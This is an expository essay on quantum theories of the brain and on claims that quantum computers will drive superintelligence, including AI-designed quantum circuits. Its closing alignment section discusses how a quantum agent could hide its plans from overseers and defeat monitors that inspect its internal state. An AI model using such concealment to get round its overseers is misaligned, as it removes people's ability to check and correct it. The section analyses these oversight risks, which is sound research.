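When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions flow into it through its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have these ions on both sides of the membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. Other ions and water molecules constantly collide with them, and each collision leaves a record of which side the ion was on. A single ion's superposition would last about 10^−14 seconds. A record of any one of the million ions is enough to end the neuron's superposition, so it would last only about 10^−20 seconds.

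For microtubules, Tegmark used a model in which a kink travels along the tube, reversing the electrical polarity of the tubulins as it passes. The kink carries about 1,000 times the charge of an electron. If it is in two well-separated places at once, it pulls on a nearby ion differently from each place, and the ion's motion becomes a record of the kink's position. This takes about 10^−13 seconds, even without counting collisions with water.

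The relevant brain processes take about 10^−3 to 10^−1 seconds. Even a kink crossing a short microtubule takes about 5 × 10^−7 seconds, five million times longer than its superposition would last.

Tegmark also distinguishes decoherence from energy loss. A grain of dust moving through water needs many collisions to slow down, but a single collision can reveal where it is. A vibration in a protein might therefore last long after it has stopped being in a superposition. This matters because people who argue for a quantum brain often cite long-lasting oscillations.

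According to Tegmark, consciousness would be classical even if some undiscovered part of the brain were well isolated, because that part would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons. This argument is less decisive against quantum computation, because a laboratory quantum computer also loses its superposition when it delivers its result, after interference has already shaped that result. Orch OR similarly assumes that isolated quantum phases alternate with classical ones. The more serious problem is keeping part of the brain isolated for long enough to compute.

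### The reply and the response

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that neurons can't be in a superposition of firing and resting for any useful time, and say that Orch OR doesn't need this. They object that Tegmark's travelling kink isn't part of their theory, in which each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes. They changed Tegmark's microtubule calculation in three ways:

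- They reduced the distance between the superposed positions from 24 nanometres, the width of the tube, to a few femtometres, the size of an atomic nucleus.
- They treated the tubulin as an electric dipole, with positive and negative ends, rather than as a net charge. A dipole has a weaker effect on distant ions.
- They allowed for the way water weakens electric forces.

The result was 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, about a billion times longer than Tegmark's. Most of the difference comes from the distance, which is about ten million times smaller. They then argued that a gel of actin, another structural protein, could surround bundles of microtubules during the quantum phase and keep stray ions away. This would extend the time to between 10^−2 and 10^−1 seconds, the duration Orch OR originally required.

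However, their calculation uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while Orch OR needs about 20 billion in one superposition. The interference would end if the surroundings recorded the state of any one of them. If each tubulin disturbs its own surroundings independently, the time in their formula is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins, about 140,000. This reduces an estimate of 10^−4 seconds to less than a nanosecond, and one of 10^−1 seconds to less than a microsecond.

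Hagan and colleagues also noted that Tegmark's formula implies superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, although real quantum devices usually have to be kept cold. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, traced this to an approximation that treats the nearby ion as having a fairly definite position. At body temperature, the quantum uncertainty in the ion's position is only about 0.01 nanometres, far less than its distance from the microtubule, so the approximation holds. It fails only very close to absolute zero, where a different formula applies and cooling makes superpositions last longer, as expected. The strange behaviour at low temperatures is therefore no reason to reject Tegmark's estimate for a living brain.

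Rosa and Faber made their own estimates and concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence:

| Superposition | Source | Estimated duration |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and resting | Tegmark | 10^−20 to 10^−19 seconds |
| Kink in two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10^−13 seconds |
| Tubulin in two states | Hagan and colleagues | 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds |
| Microtubules shielded by gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds |
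| Microtubule interacting with an ion | Rosa and Faber | 10^−9 seconds |
| Microtubule interacting as a dipole | Rosa and Faber | 10^−16 seconds |

They don't rule out a quantum brain altogether. They suggest that coherence might build up in a protected system until decoherence ends it, and that this decoherence, rather than gravitational collapse, produces consciousness. They accept that this would mean giving up Penrose's claim that the mind is non-computable.

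The physicist Henry Stapp responded to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Stapp's theory, in which thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects, assumes that decoherence is strong. Stapp writes that quantum computers do not use these effects, so the theory gives no reason to expect a quantum speedup in the brain.

### The missing qubit

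A longer coherence time would help only if microtubules contained something that could serve as a qubit. *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013) argues that Orch OR no longer specifies one. Earlier versions used tubulins that switched between two shapes as qubits. Reimers and colleagues had found that the switch would be an irreversible chemical reaction, which can't maintain a superposition, and Hameroff and Penrose have since dropped that mechanism.

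The 2014 version of the theory suggests electric dipoles, magnetic dipoles or nuclear spins instead. Reimers and colleagues object that these electric dipoles are brief fluctuations in the electron clouds of molecules, which don't provide the distinct states that a qubit needs. The theory doesn't explain how the states of the magnetic dipoles or nuclear spins would arise, become entangled or stay coherent.

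Defenders of Orch OR often compare microtubules to a laser, in which a steady supply of energy keeps the light coherent at room temperature. In 1968, Herbert Fröhlich proposed that living cells could similarly feed energy into molecular vibrations until most of it collected in a single mode. Reimers and colleagues calculated that such a state would be extremely incoherent. Even its classical effects would need some components to be hotter than 500 kelvin (about 230 °C) for the system to work at room temperature.

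Error correction is another possible defence. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the computation could run along a microtubule while error correction runs around it, following the spirals formed by the tubulins. But error correction also needs helper qubits, gates and a decoder, and they don't identify structures that could serve as these.

Hameroff and Penrose regard measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan as evidence of quantum states in microtubules. Beginning in 2009, the group reported that microtubules normally conduct electricity very poorly but extremely well at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz. A whole microtubule also conducted better than a single tubulin, and longer microtubules better than shorter ones. These are surprising properties for a protein, but resonance and good conduction don't by themselves show that a superposition lasts. Reimers and colleagues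 see no way to connect the measurements to the theory without a defined qubit.

Other researchers have questioned whether enough microtubules have the arrangement of tubulins best suited to the theory. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) reports the reply that quantum effects may occur only in those with a suitable geometry. But if these are a small fraction of the total, more neurons would have to take part to reach the required E_G.

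### Coherence in warm tissue

Critics of the decoherence argument point out that organisms seem to use quantum effects at body temperature. Their most common examples are photosynthesis and bird navigation.

In photosynthesis, proteins capture light and pass its energy to where the cell can use it. Experiments found oscillating signals that suggested the energy travels along several routes in superposition. Later work attributed much of the longer-lasting signal to molecular vibrations instead. Either way, the transfer takes only picoseconds, so it doesn't need long coherence. Reimers and colleagues put the usual range for quantum processes that involve electron motion at 10 femtoseconds to 30 picoseconds. Even 30 picoseconds is about 800 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

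Birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electron spins in a protein in the eye. The field slightly changes how the two spins evolve, which affects the products of a chemical reaction. Spins interact much more weakly with their surroundings than electric charges do, so they could plausibly stay coherent for around a microsecond. If this explanation is right, birds have evolved to use a delicate quantum effect in a warm body. But the effect involves two electrons at a time, and the bird needs only the average result of many separate reactions, so it doesn't have to keep billions of proteins entangled.

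These examples show that warm, wet conditions don't by themselves rule out a quantum effect in biology. How long coherence lasts depends on what is in superposition and how strongly the surroundings respond to it, so each proposal needs its own calculation.

### The underground test

Experiments can also test the collapse itself. In Diósi's version of the model, collapse happens at random and gives particles tiny kicks. Charged particles emit radiation when kicked, so ordinary matter should give off very faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, calculated how much radiation to expect and looked for it at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks most cosmic rays.

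The expected amount of radiation depends on how concentrated each particle's mass is in the model. A smaller effective size means stronger collapse and more radiation. The natural choice is to take the size from ordinary quantum mechanics, which leaves no parameter to adjust. Donadi and colleagues concluded that their measurements rule out this version.

The model could survive if the effective size is larger, but that would be a problem for Orch OR. Spreading out the mass reduces E_G, so even more tubulins would have to join the superposition for it to collapse in time. Hameroff and Penrose based their figure of 20 billion tubulins on the size of a carbon nucleus.

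Another way to defend the theory is to deny that collapse produces radiation. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes Penrose's own version of collapse as radiation-free and still plausible. The Gran Sasso result would not rule out this version, because the experiment tested only for radiation. A direct test would be to put a small object into a superposition and see whether it collapses in the predicted time. Hameroff and Penrose suggest using a crystal 10 micrometres across, held for seconds or minutes in two positions at once, separated by about the width of an atomic nucleus.

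Physicists are still debating how much the underground result rules out. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) discusses its consequences for consciousness, and *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) discusses the collapse model itself. Physicists have also searched for the same kind of radiation with two other detectors, the Majorana Demonstrator and XENONnT. Finding it would support the idea that collapse is physical, but would not show that brains use collapse.

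### Light and anaesthetics

Supporters of quantum theories of the brain have more recently pointed to experiments on microtubules and light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many tryptophans are arranged in a regular pattern, they can share the absorbed energy and emit it together, faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. Experimenters reported that assembled microtubules emit a larger share of the absorbed light than separate tubulins do, as calculations of superradiance had predicted.

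This would be a real collective effect in a warm protein structure. But it occurs in the short time between absorbing and emitting light, and a classical model of small interacting antennas can reproduce much of its behaviour. For the effect to play a part in thought, the brain would need a source of ultraviolet light and some way for the emitted light to affect neurons. Quantum computation would also require controllable interactions that work like gates.

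Anaesthesia provides another line of evidence. Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetic gases switch off consciousness by acting on microtubules. In one experiment, researchers gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the reflex that makes an animal turn over when placed on its back.

The result suggests that microtubules might play a part in anaesthesia, but that part could be entirely classical. Neurons use microtubules to transport the components of their synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons communicate. The drug might also affect muscles, breathing or the way the body handles the gas. Experiments could distinguish these possibilities by measuring brain activity and the concentration of the anaesthetic as well as the reflex. But none of these measurements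 would detect a superposition, so even strong evidence that anaesthetics act on microtubules wouldn't establish Orch OR.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher asked which part of the brain's chemistry could keep a quantum state for longest. His answer was the nucleus of phosphorus, which can serve as a qubit because its spin can point up or down. The electrons around the nucleus protect it from collisions. Unlike many other nuclei, it is also insensitive to changing electric fields, so only weak magnetic disturbances affect it.

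The proposal works roughly like this:

1. An enzyme splits a molecule that contains two linked phosphates. The two phosphorus spins can come out entangled.
2. The phosphates become part of separate Posner molecules, which are clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates. The most common forms of calcium and oxygen have no nuclear spin, so they don't disturb the phosphorus.
3. The Posner molecules enter different neurons while their spins remain entangled.
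4. When two Posner molecules meet, their spins affect whether they stick together. Molecules that stick are more likely to break apart and release their calcium.
5. Calcium inside a neuron helps to trigger the release of chemical signals, so entangled spins could make distant neurons more likely to fire together.

Fisher's qubits are much better defined than those of Orch OR, and his proposal needs no change to quantum mechanics. Tegmark's figures don't apply to it because they are for charges that move over nanometres, and a nuclear spin can change direction without moving any charge.

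The phosphorus spins aren't completely isolated, though, because the six in each Posner molecule act on one another. This can spread the entanglement over the whole molecule, where it becomes harder to use. Later calculations gave much shorter coherence times than Fisher's original estimate, but the times depend strongly on the molecule's shape. Some effects of the interactions cancel out if the molecule is highly symmetrical, but fewer do if it keeps changing shape in water.

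Long coherence is only one requirement. The enzyme has to create entanglement reliably, the molecules have to reach other neurons intact, and the way they stick together has to depend on their spins. Calcium from a few molecules must then have an effect despite all the other calcium signals in the cell. Even if all this happened, the result might be only a correlation between neurons, not a quantum computation.

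### Isotopes as a test

Nuclear spin has little effect on most chemistry, so any role it has in biology would be easy to overlook. Researchers can look for one by comparing isotopes of an element, which have almost the same chemical behaviour but can have different nuclear spins. If a drug's effect on the brain changes with the isotope, nuclear spin may be involved.

Xenon is suitable for testing whether nuclear spin affects anaesthesia because it is an anaesthetic that hardly reacts with anything. An experiment on mice compared several of its isotopes and found that those with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without. The isotopes also differ in mass, but only by a few percent, so it is hard to see how mass alone could have a large effect. One proposed explanation, similar to the one for bird navigation, is that the xenon nucleus disturbs a pair of electron spins in a reaction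 that matters for anaesthesia. That would make brain chemistry sensitive to a quantum effect without any computation in superposition.

Lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, provides a less clear test. Lithium-6 and lithium-7 have reportedly had different effects on the behaviour of rats, and Fisher suggested that lithium might replace calcium in Posner molecules and disturb the phosphorus spins. But both isotopes have nuclear spin, and lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier, which could change how quickly the ions move through channels or bind to proteins.

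For Fisher's proposal, a stronger test would find entangled phosphorus spins in Posner molecules, show that the spins change how the molecules stick together, and then show that disturbing the spins changes how neurons fire. An isotope effect on an animal's behaviour leaves too many of these steps untested. It also needs independent replication, because small differences in dose, purity or handling can affect behaviour.

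### What each proposal would mean for machines

If the brain depends on quantum mechanics only through its chemistry, engineers don't need quantum hardware to reproduce what it does. A classical computer couldn't feasibly simulate every molecule exactly, but a useful model of a neuron doesn't need that much detail. It can use measured reaction rates and electrical properties, much as an aircraft designer can model airflow without following each molecule of air.

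The same is probably true if the brain relies on tunnelling or on the spins of electron pairs, since a model needs only the resulting reaction rates. If the brain also uses quantum randomness, a machine could get random numbers from a small physical device without having to keep a large superposition coherent.

If Fisher's proposal were true and the spins carried out real computations, a faithful simulation of the brain might need a quantum computer to run at a practical speed. It would also show engineers that useful entanglement can survive in warm liquid. But evolution could have used quantum computation for a task that classical machines do in another way, perhaps just as fast.

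If Orch OR is right, an ordinary quantum computer couldn't reproduce the non-computable part of thought, however many qubits it had. A machine would need large, well-isolated superpositions that collapse through gravity, with outcomes selected by a law that is still unknown. The formula for τ doesn't require the material to be tubulin, so an artificial device could in principle do this, but engineers would first have to know the law.

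Without its non-computable part, Orch OR would mainly be a theory of experience. It might imply that a classical machine isn't conscious, but it wouldn't imply that the machine reasons badly. A participant in the forum discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* similarly distinguishes human-like from human-level AI, and suggests that quantum effects could be necessary for consciousness but unimportant for intelligence.

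## The dispute over a quantum route to superintelligence

Most people who expect quantum computers to lead to superintelligence argue from computing power rather than from a theory of the brain. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an intelligence explosion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later tied such predictions to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth has slowed as transistors approach their minimum size, so some people hope that quantum computers will keep computing power growing.

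Grabowska and Gunia, who criticised this reasoning in 2024, trace it through several earlier writers. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked superintelligence to growth in computing power that quantum technology would drive. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote in 2013 that quantum computing would be one of several technologies behind the singularity, the point at which technology changes human life beyond prediction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also predicted, in a 2018 work, that quantum computers would bring the singularity closer.

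Smaller transistors sped up computing in general, but quantum computers speed up only particular tasks, which weakens these predictions. The bolder claim that AI can't succeed without quantum hardware seems to be rare among academics. *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, a forum discussion, was started by someone who had heard the claim only from interested amateurs.

### The case from inside the industry

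Spiropulu and Neven (2026) make a much more detailed case in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have a commercial interest in the question. They claim that AI with access to quantum computers will do things no purely classical AI can, and that all advanced AI will have such access by the field's centenary in the 2050s. They don't explicitly predict superintelligence.

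The most general argument for a quantum route is that physics determines which operations a machine can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. A system with both quantum and classical hardware can do everything that a system with only one kind can. But money spent on qubits can't also buy classical chips, so quantum hardware has to be worth more than the chips it replaces.

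Optimisation is one of their main examples. They expect quantum computers to find better solutions than classical computers can in the same time, sometimes with an exponential advantage, and cite decoded quantum interferometry as evidence. A later paper from JPMorganChase, *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026), rules out such an advantage for one class of decoders. The polynomial problem described earlier seems unaffected, because its decoder has to process the whole message at once.

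The largest potential gain is in training neural networks. Suppose a network has n weights and learns from n examples in t passes. Classical training takes about t × n² steps. Spiropulu and Neven cite a quantum algorithm that takes about n steps to load the data and log n steps for each pass. With a billion examples and 100 passes, the quantum algorithm takes about a billion steps instead of 10^20. But it works only for certain networks and needs a large quantum memory. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows yet how to build a fault-tolerant quantum memory of that kind at an acceptable cost.

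They also say we don't yet know whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice. Researchers discovered by trial and error that classical neural networks work, and still can't fully explain why. Quantum versions may need the same kind of testing on much larger machines than exist today. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a proof as evidence against quantum learning, but it isn't a reason to expect success.

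Another suggestion is that AI systems could coordinate their actions by sharing entangled qubits. In the experiment with QUALL-E, entanglement raises the best success rate from 75% to about 85%. Spiropulu and Neven mention similar uses in bridge and in trading on distant stock exchanges. Entanglement helps only if the players cannot exchange messages, because otherwise they can coordinate without it.

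The last part of their case concerns consciousness. Neven and colleagues have proposed that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms, and that linking a brain coherently to a quantum computer could expand a person's experience. Even if both ideas were true, they wouldn't show that a quantum machine solves problems better.

In July 2026, IBM's director of research, Jay Gambetta, declared, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." In *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC*, the newsletter Quantum Pirates points out that IBM didn't claim its machines could find profitable drugs or improve supply chains. In *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check* (December 2023), Gent reports that Yuval Boger, the chief marketing officer of the quantum computing company QuEra, said hype about quantum computing helps to attract investors and talented people but leads to disappointment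 later.

### Grabowska and Gunia's argument

Grabowska and Gunia conclude that quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence. Their main argument has four premises:

1. Artificial superintelligence depends on growth in computing power.
2. Classical computers face two barriers. They can't compute some functions at all, and they can't solve some other problems, such as NP-complete ones, in a feasible time.
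3. To bring about superintelligence, quantum computers would have to cross these barriers.
4. They can't. Hypercomputation would need infinite resources that physics doesn't provide, and quantum computers probably can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently either.

The fourth premise is well supported, although Grabowska and Gunia overstate it when they write that BQP doesn't overlap with NP. The yes-or-no version of factoring belongs to both.

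The third premise is the weak one. As far as anyone knows, no human scientist has computed an uncomputable function or had a fast general method for NP-complete problems. A machine that thought like the best scientists, but a thousand times faster, wouldn't need either ability. Bostrom calls this speed superintelligence, and Grabowska and Gunia include it in their own list of possible forms of superintelligence.

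An intellect qualitatively better than ours might not need to cross the barriers either. NP-completeness concerns solving every instance of a problem, including the worst ones, but good reasoning often needs only a good answer to the instance at hand. Grabowska and Gunia note that exact inference in Bayesian networks, a standard way to reason about uncertain events, is NP-hard. But they cite evidence that people look for satisfactory solutions rather than optimal ones. A machine could do the same and still find much better solutions than people do.

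The argument would also rule out too much. If superintelligence required crossing both barriers, no classical computer could reach it either, because the barriers apply to every classical computer. Grabowska and Gunia don't claim this, and they say explicitly that superintelligence may be possible. Their standard for a "contribution" is also very high, since a machine that did some important task ten times faster would contribute without crossing either barrier.

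A more modest version of the argument works better. Quantum computers can make a large difference to intelligence only if they greatly speed up the computations it depends on, and nobody has shown that they would. Grabowska and Gunia give this some support in their discussion of quantum versions of existing AI methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the time goes into interacting with the environment. If a robot needs a million attempts of ten seconds each to learn a task, it practises for nearly four months however fast its processor is. A good simulation can shorten this, but classical computers can run simulations too.

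### What other sceptics concede

Aaronson, Troyer and Orzel don't claim that quantum computers can't contribute to AI. They doubt that the contribution will be large or general.

In *Quantum Computing: Between Hope and Hype*, Aaronson lists the main uses of quantum computers as simulating quantum systems and breaking some kinds of encryption, the same ones he would have listed in 1998. For optimisation and machine learning, he expects "trench warfare, not just magically speeding up everything", with quantum methods beating the best classical ones only in some cases. But he concedes, "We can of course hope that new quantum algorithms will be discovered." He expects useful error-corrected machines within a decade, unless something surprising prevents them.

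Matthias Troyer is sceptical even though he leads Microsoft's work on quantum computing. He told Gent that slow qubits limit how fast data can enter and leave a quantum computer. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expects the rate to be thousands or millions of times lower than for classical machines. A 10-terabyte training set that a classical computer reads in 17 minutes would take 12 days to load at a thousandth of that speed, and 32 years at a millionth. Troyer thinks quantum computers will be practical only for problems with little data and exponential speedups. He concedes that these could include the design of new materials, and that "materials have a huge impact on mankind".

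In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Orzel (2025) advises readers to stop listening to anyone who tells them that quantum computing is the key to AI, or that it is needed to extend Moore's law. People who make either claim treat quantum computers as a way to speed up everything. Orzel accepts that AI and quantum mechanics both consist largely of linear algebra, and writes that "maybe that's an angle of attack". But he sees no clear sign that AI uses the right kind of linear algebra for a quantum speedup.

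AI progress in 2025 and 2026 supports the sceptics on one point, since the leading systems run on classical chips and now do difficult mathematics. One of Anthropic's models helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. According to 72news.ru (2026), another took less than two weeks to translate a proof of Fermat's last theorem into code that a computer can check. The researchers at JPMorganChase credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with finding a connection they used in their result on decoded quantum interferometry.

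These examples make it hard to argue that advanced reasoning requires quantum hardware, especially since Penrose based his case against classical machines on mathematics. But they don't show that classical chips are enough for superintelligence or that quantum hardware would be useless. The same AI systems might achieve more in fields such as chemistry if they could use a quantum computer.

### Better materials and better data

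A quantum computer could help AI without running any part of it. If the computer accurately simulated strongly entangled materials, engineers might use the results to design better chips or superconductors, and classical AI would then run on the improved hardware.

The estimated computing work needed for such simulations has fallen sharply. A common test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms in an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The Russian article *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026) reports that calculating its lowest energy was estimated in 2017 to take about 50 trillion Toffoli gates and is now estimated to take about 340 million. If the gates run one after another and take 170 microseconds each, as in the earlier estimate for superconducting machines, the calculation would take about 16 hours instead of 270 years.

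Each such calculation gives the energy of one cluster, and designing a material usually takes many calculations. Philipp Harbach of the pharmaceutical company Merck KGaA told Gent that most of the chemistry problems his company cares about involve screening many molecules quickly, and that approximations are good enough for most quantum chemistry. After a successful simulation, people still have to make the material, test it and build factories that can use it. This route could therefore matter for AI hardware, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in intelligence.

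Quantum computers might also produce training data for classical models. Chemists already train such models on accurate calculations for a limited number of molecules, then use them to make quick predictions for others. Spiropulu and Neven argue that quantum computers could supply better data where electrons interact too strongly for classical methods. But they might produce it slowly. At 16 hours per calculation for problems as hard as FeMoco, one machine would produce about 550 results a year.

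A quantum computer can also help interpret measurements. Google and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have used one to work out geometric details of small organic molecules from how their atomic nuclei interact magnetically. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins, which could help where data are scarce, for example on proteins attached to a cell membrane. Scientists took about fifty years to assemble the database of protein structures on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes.

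Data like these would mainly improve an AI system's knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. They would do little to help it learn to negotiate, write or plan a journey. A system with excellent physical data might still speed up research in many fields, including computer design.

### AI that improves quantum computers

AI currently helps quantum computing more than the reverse, for example in error correction. Google's neural network AlphaQubit learned to decode errors by training on simulated data and then on measurements from real hardware, and it made fewer mistakes than the best decoders designed by people. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) describes a newer neural decoder that reduced error rates by a factor of up to 17 compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster.

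AI can also help operate quantum computers. QuEra (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written software to control the lasers in one of QuEra's machines. According to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*, the software restored the laser system in 695 of 700 timed trials covering seven kinds of fault, and never falsely reported success. The software takes seconds, while an expert needs minutes. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* explains that newer machines may need more and more lasers and that few people know how to adjust them.

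In October 2026, Andi Gu and colleagues from Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra posted a preprint on quantum circuits designed by Claude Mythos 5. They chose eight building blocks of larger quantum algorithms, from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers describe a task in ordinary language.
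2. Claude writes a Python program that specifies a circuit.
3. A separate program tests the circuit and multiplies its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. A lower score is better.
4. Claude uses the result to write another version, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers could test these circuits on classical computers because each circuit's calculation is easy to check on ordinary inputs. The circuits become useful in a quantum computer when they do the same calculation on a superposition.

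Claude's designs needed both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones in seven of the eight tasks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. Improvements in the combined score ranged from a factor of 4.1, for a chemistry routine, to more than 9,100, for a decoder used in decoded quantum interferometry. That decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, which implies about 115 times fewer gates. Lupa.cz identifies it as a decoder for Hermitian codes, a more complicated relative of the Reed–Solomon code.

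The eighth task was modular inversion, finding the number that gives 1 when multiplied by a given number, ignoring multiples of a fixed number. The inverse of 3 modulo 11 is 4, because 3 times 4 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. Quantum attacks on elliptic-curve encryption need this operation many times. A fast classical method called divsteps chooses between different steps as it goes, and a reversible circuit normally has to store those choices in extra qubits. In a 53-hour run, Claude found a formula that works out each choice from the numbers that remain, so the circuit doesn't have to store them. This is similar to the condition that Yuan and colleagues found for branching in superposition.

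Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* compares one of the resulting circuits for adding points on an elliptic curve with earlier designs by Luo and colleagues and by Schrottenloher:

| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.5 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

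Claude's circuit needs about 17 times fewer gates than Luo's but 12% more qubits. Schrottenloher's older design has an even lower combined score, so Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* calls the result a trade-off rather than a 17-fold speedup. Claude's design is most useful for a machine with few qubits to spare.

For a decoder of Reed–Solomon codes, Claude replaced the classical decoding method in Google's earlier circuit with a different one and reduced the number of gates by a factor of 12. It also traded some reliability for fewer qubits by setting aside 19 for certain intermediate data, instead of the 665 that the worst case requires. In 403 million simulations, about one run in 10,000 needed more than 19 and would have failed, which the researchers consider acceptable for this use.

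Making one component more efficient doesn't make the whole algorithm more efficient by the same factor. If this decoder accounted for 90% of an algorithm's gates, a 12-fold reduction in the decoder's gates would reduce the algorithm's total about 5.7-fold. Nobody has run the new circuits on quantum hardware, and the score leaves out the overhead of error correction. The tests cover only a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. The researchers formally checked key mathematical claims but not the complete circuits. People also influenced the search by occasionally prompting Claude to consider less familiar approaches.

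Anthropic and QuEra have an interest in good results, but other researchers have also found that the approach works. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), a Google paper, describes independent work with AI agents on many of the same tasks and reports that further improvements are possible on three of them. In November, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) applied language models to factoring. At 170 microseconds each, a billion Toffoli gates in sequence would take about two days. Better error-correcting codes are also reducing the number of qubits needed. Lupa.cz reports an estimate by the company Iceberg Quantum that about 72,000 physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in 3.7 days, though the estimate is based on simulations.

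Spiropulu and Neven expect AI and quantum computing to improve each other in a "virtuous cycle". AI clearly helps make quantum computers cheaper and easier to run. There is much less evidence that quantum computers make AI better, which the cycle also requires. AI systems can also search for better classical algorithms, so the standard a quantum computer has to beat may keep rising.

### Quantum computing and AI alignment

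Advanced AI might be harder to control if quantum computers played even a modest role in it. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) concluded in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that quantum computing is unlikely to matter much to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They described their analysis as exploratory.

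Sevilla and Moreno argued that researchers who design an agent's goals can ignore the type of hardware, just as they ignore whether the agent will run on a graphics processor. Their main reason was that a quantum computer is a faster machine rather than a new way of thinking about a problem. It has helped researchers find faster solutions to problems they could already define precisely, but Sevilla and Moreno thought the main difficulty in alignment was that nobody had a precise definition of the whole problem. They also argued that an agent isn't safe if its safety depends on never getting a much faster computer.

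Hardware matters more to people who monitor an agent while it runs. Measuring a quantum state disturbs it, so an alarm that depends on inspecting the agent's internal state might not work. A quantum agent would also have an innocent explanation for hiding information, since it might need to preserve a superposition to get its speedup. A classical agent that encrypted its plans without a good reason would look more suspicious.

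Sevilla and Moreno's other exceptions included cases where quantum computers could help. If the overseers had a quantum computer and the agent didn't, they might be able to check work that the agent couldn't check itself, or create a reward signal it couldn't predict. Sevilla and Moreno doubted that anyone could reliably keep the agent away from such hardware. They also rejected the idea that a quantum computer naturally confines an agent. Contact with the outside world would destroy some of the agent's superposition, but an agent that accepted this loss could still act on the world.

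Later work mostly supports Sevilla and Moreno's view of quantum computers as accelerators, though the advantage can be in memory instead of speed, as in Zhao and colleagues' method for processing data streams. Sevilla and Moreno also warned that extra computing power could encourage developers to use brute-force search instead of designs that people understand. That would be a problem for alignment, but faster classical chips could cause it too.

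Perrier and Bennett's argument about quantum agents makes inspection look like a more serious problem. But if the agent's program is a classical description of a circuit, overseers can rerun it on the same inputs and stop each run at a different point to measure it, though this doesn't reveal everything about a single run. Being able to read a system's state also doesn't ensure that overseers understand it, since they can read every number in a classical neural network and still find it hard to tell what the network is doing.

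Sevilla and Moreno left open whether future systems would be true quantum agents or classical agents that use quantum computers for particular tasks. Spiropulu and Neven's "Quantum AI" includes the second kind, which is much closer to existing technology. Overseers of a classical agent could record every request it sends to the quantum computer and every answer it receives, as they can with any other tool. Only the calculation in between would be hidden. Quantum hardware would create a new alignment problem mainly if an agent kept its long-term plans in an unknown quantum state, and nobody has built such an agent.
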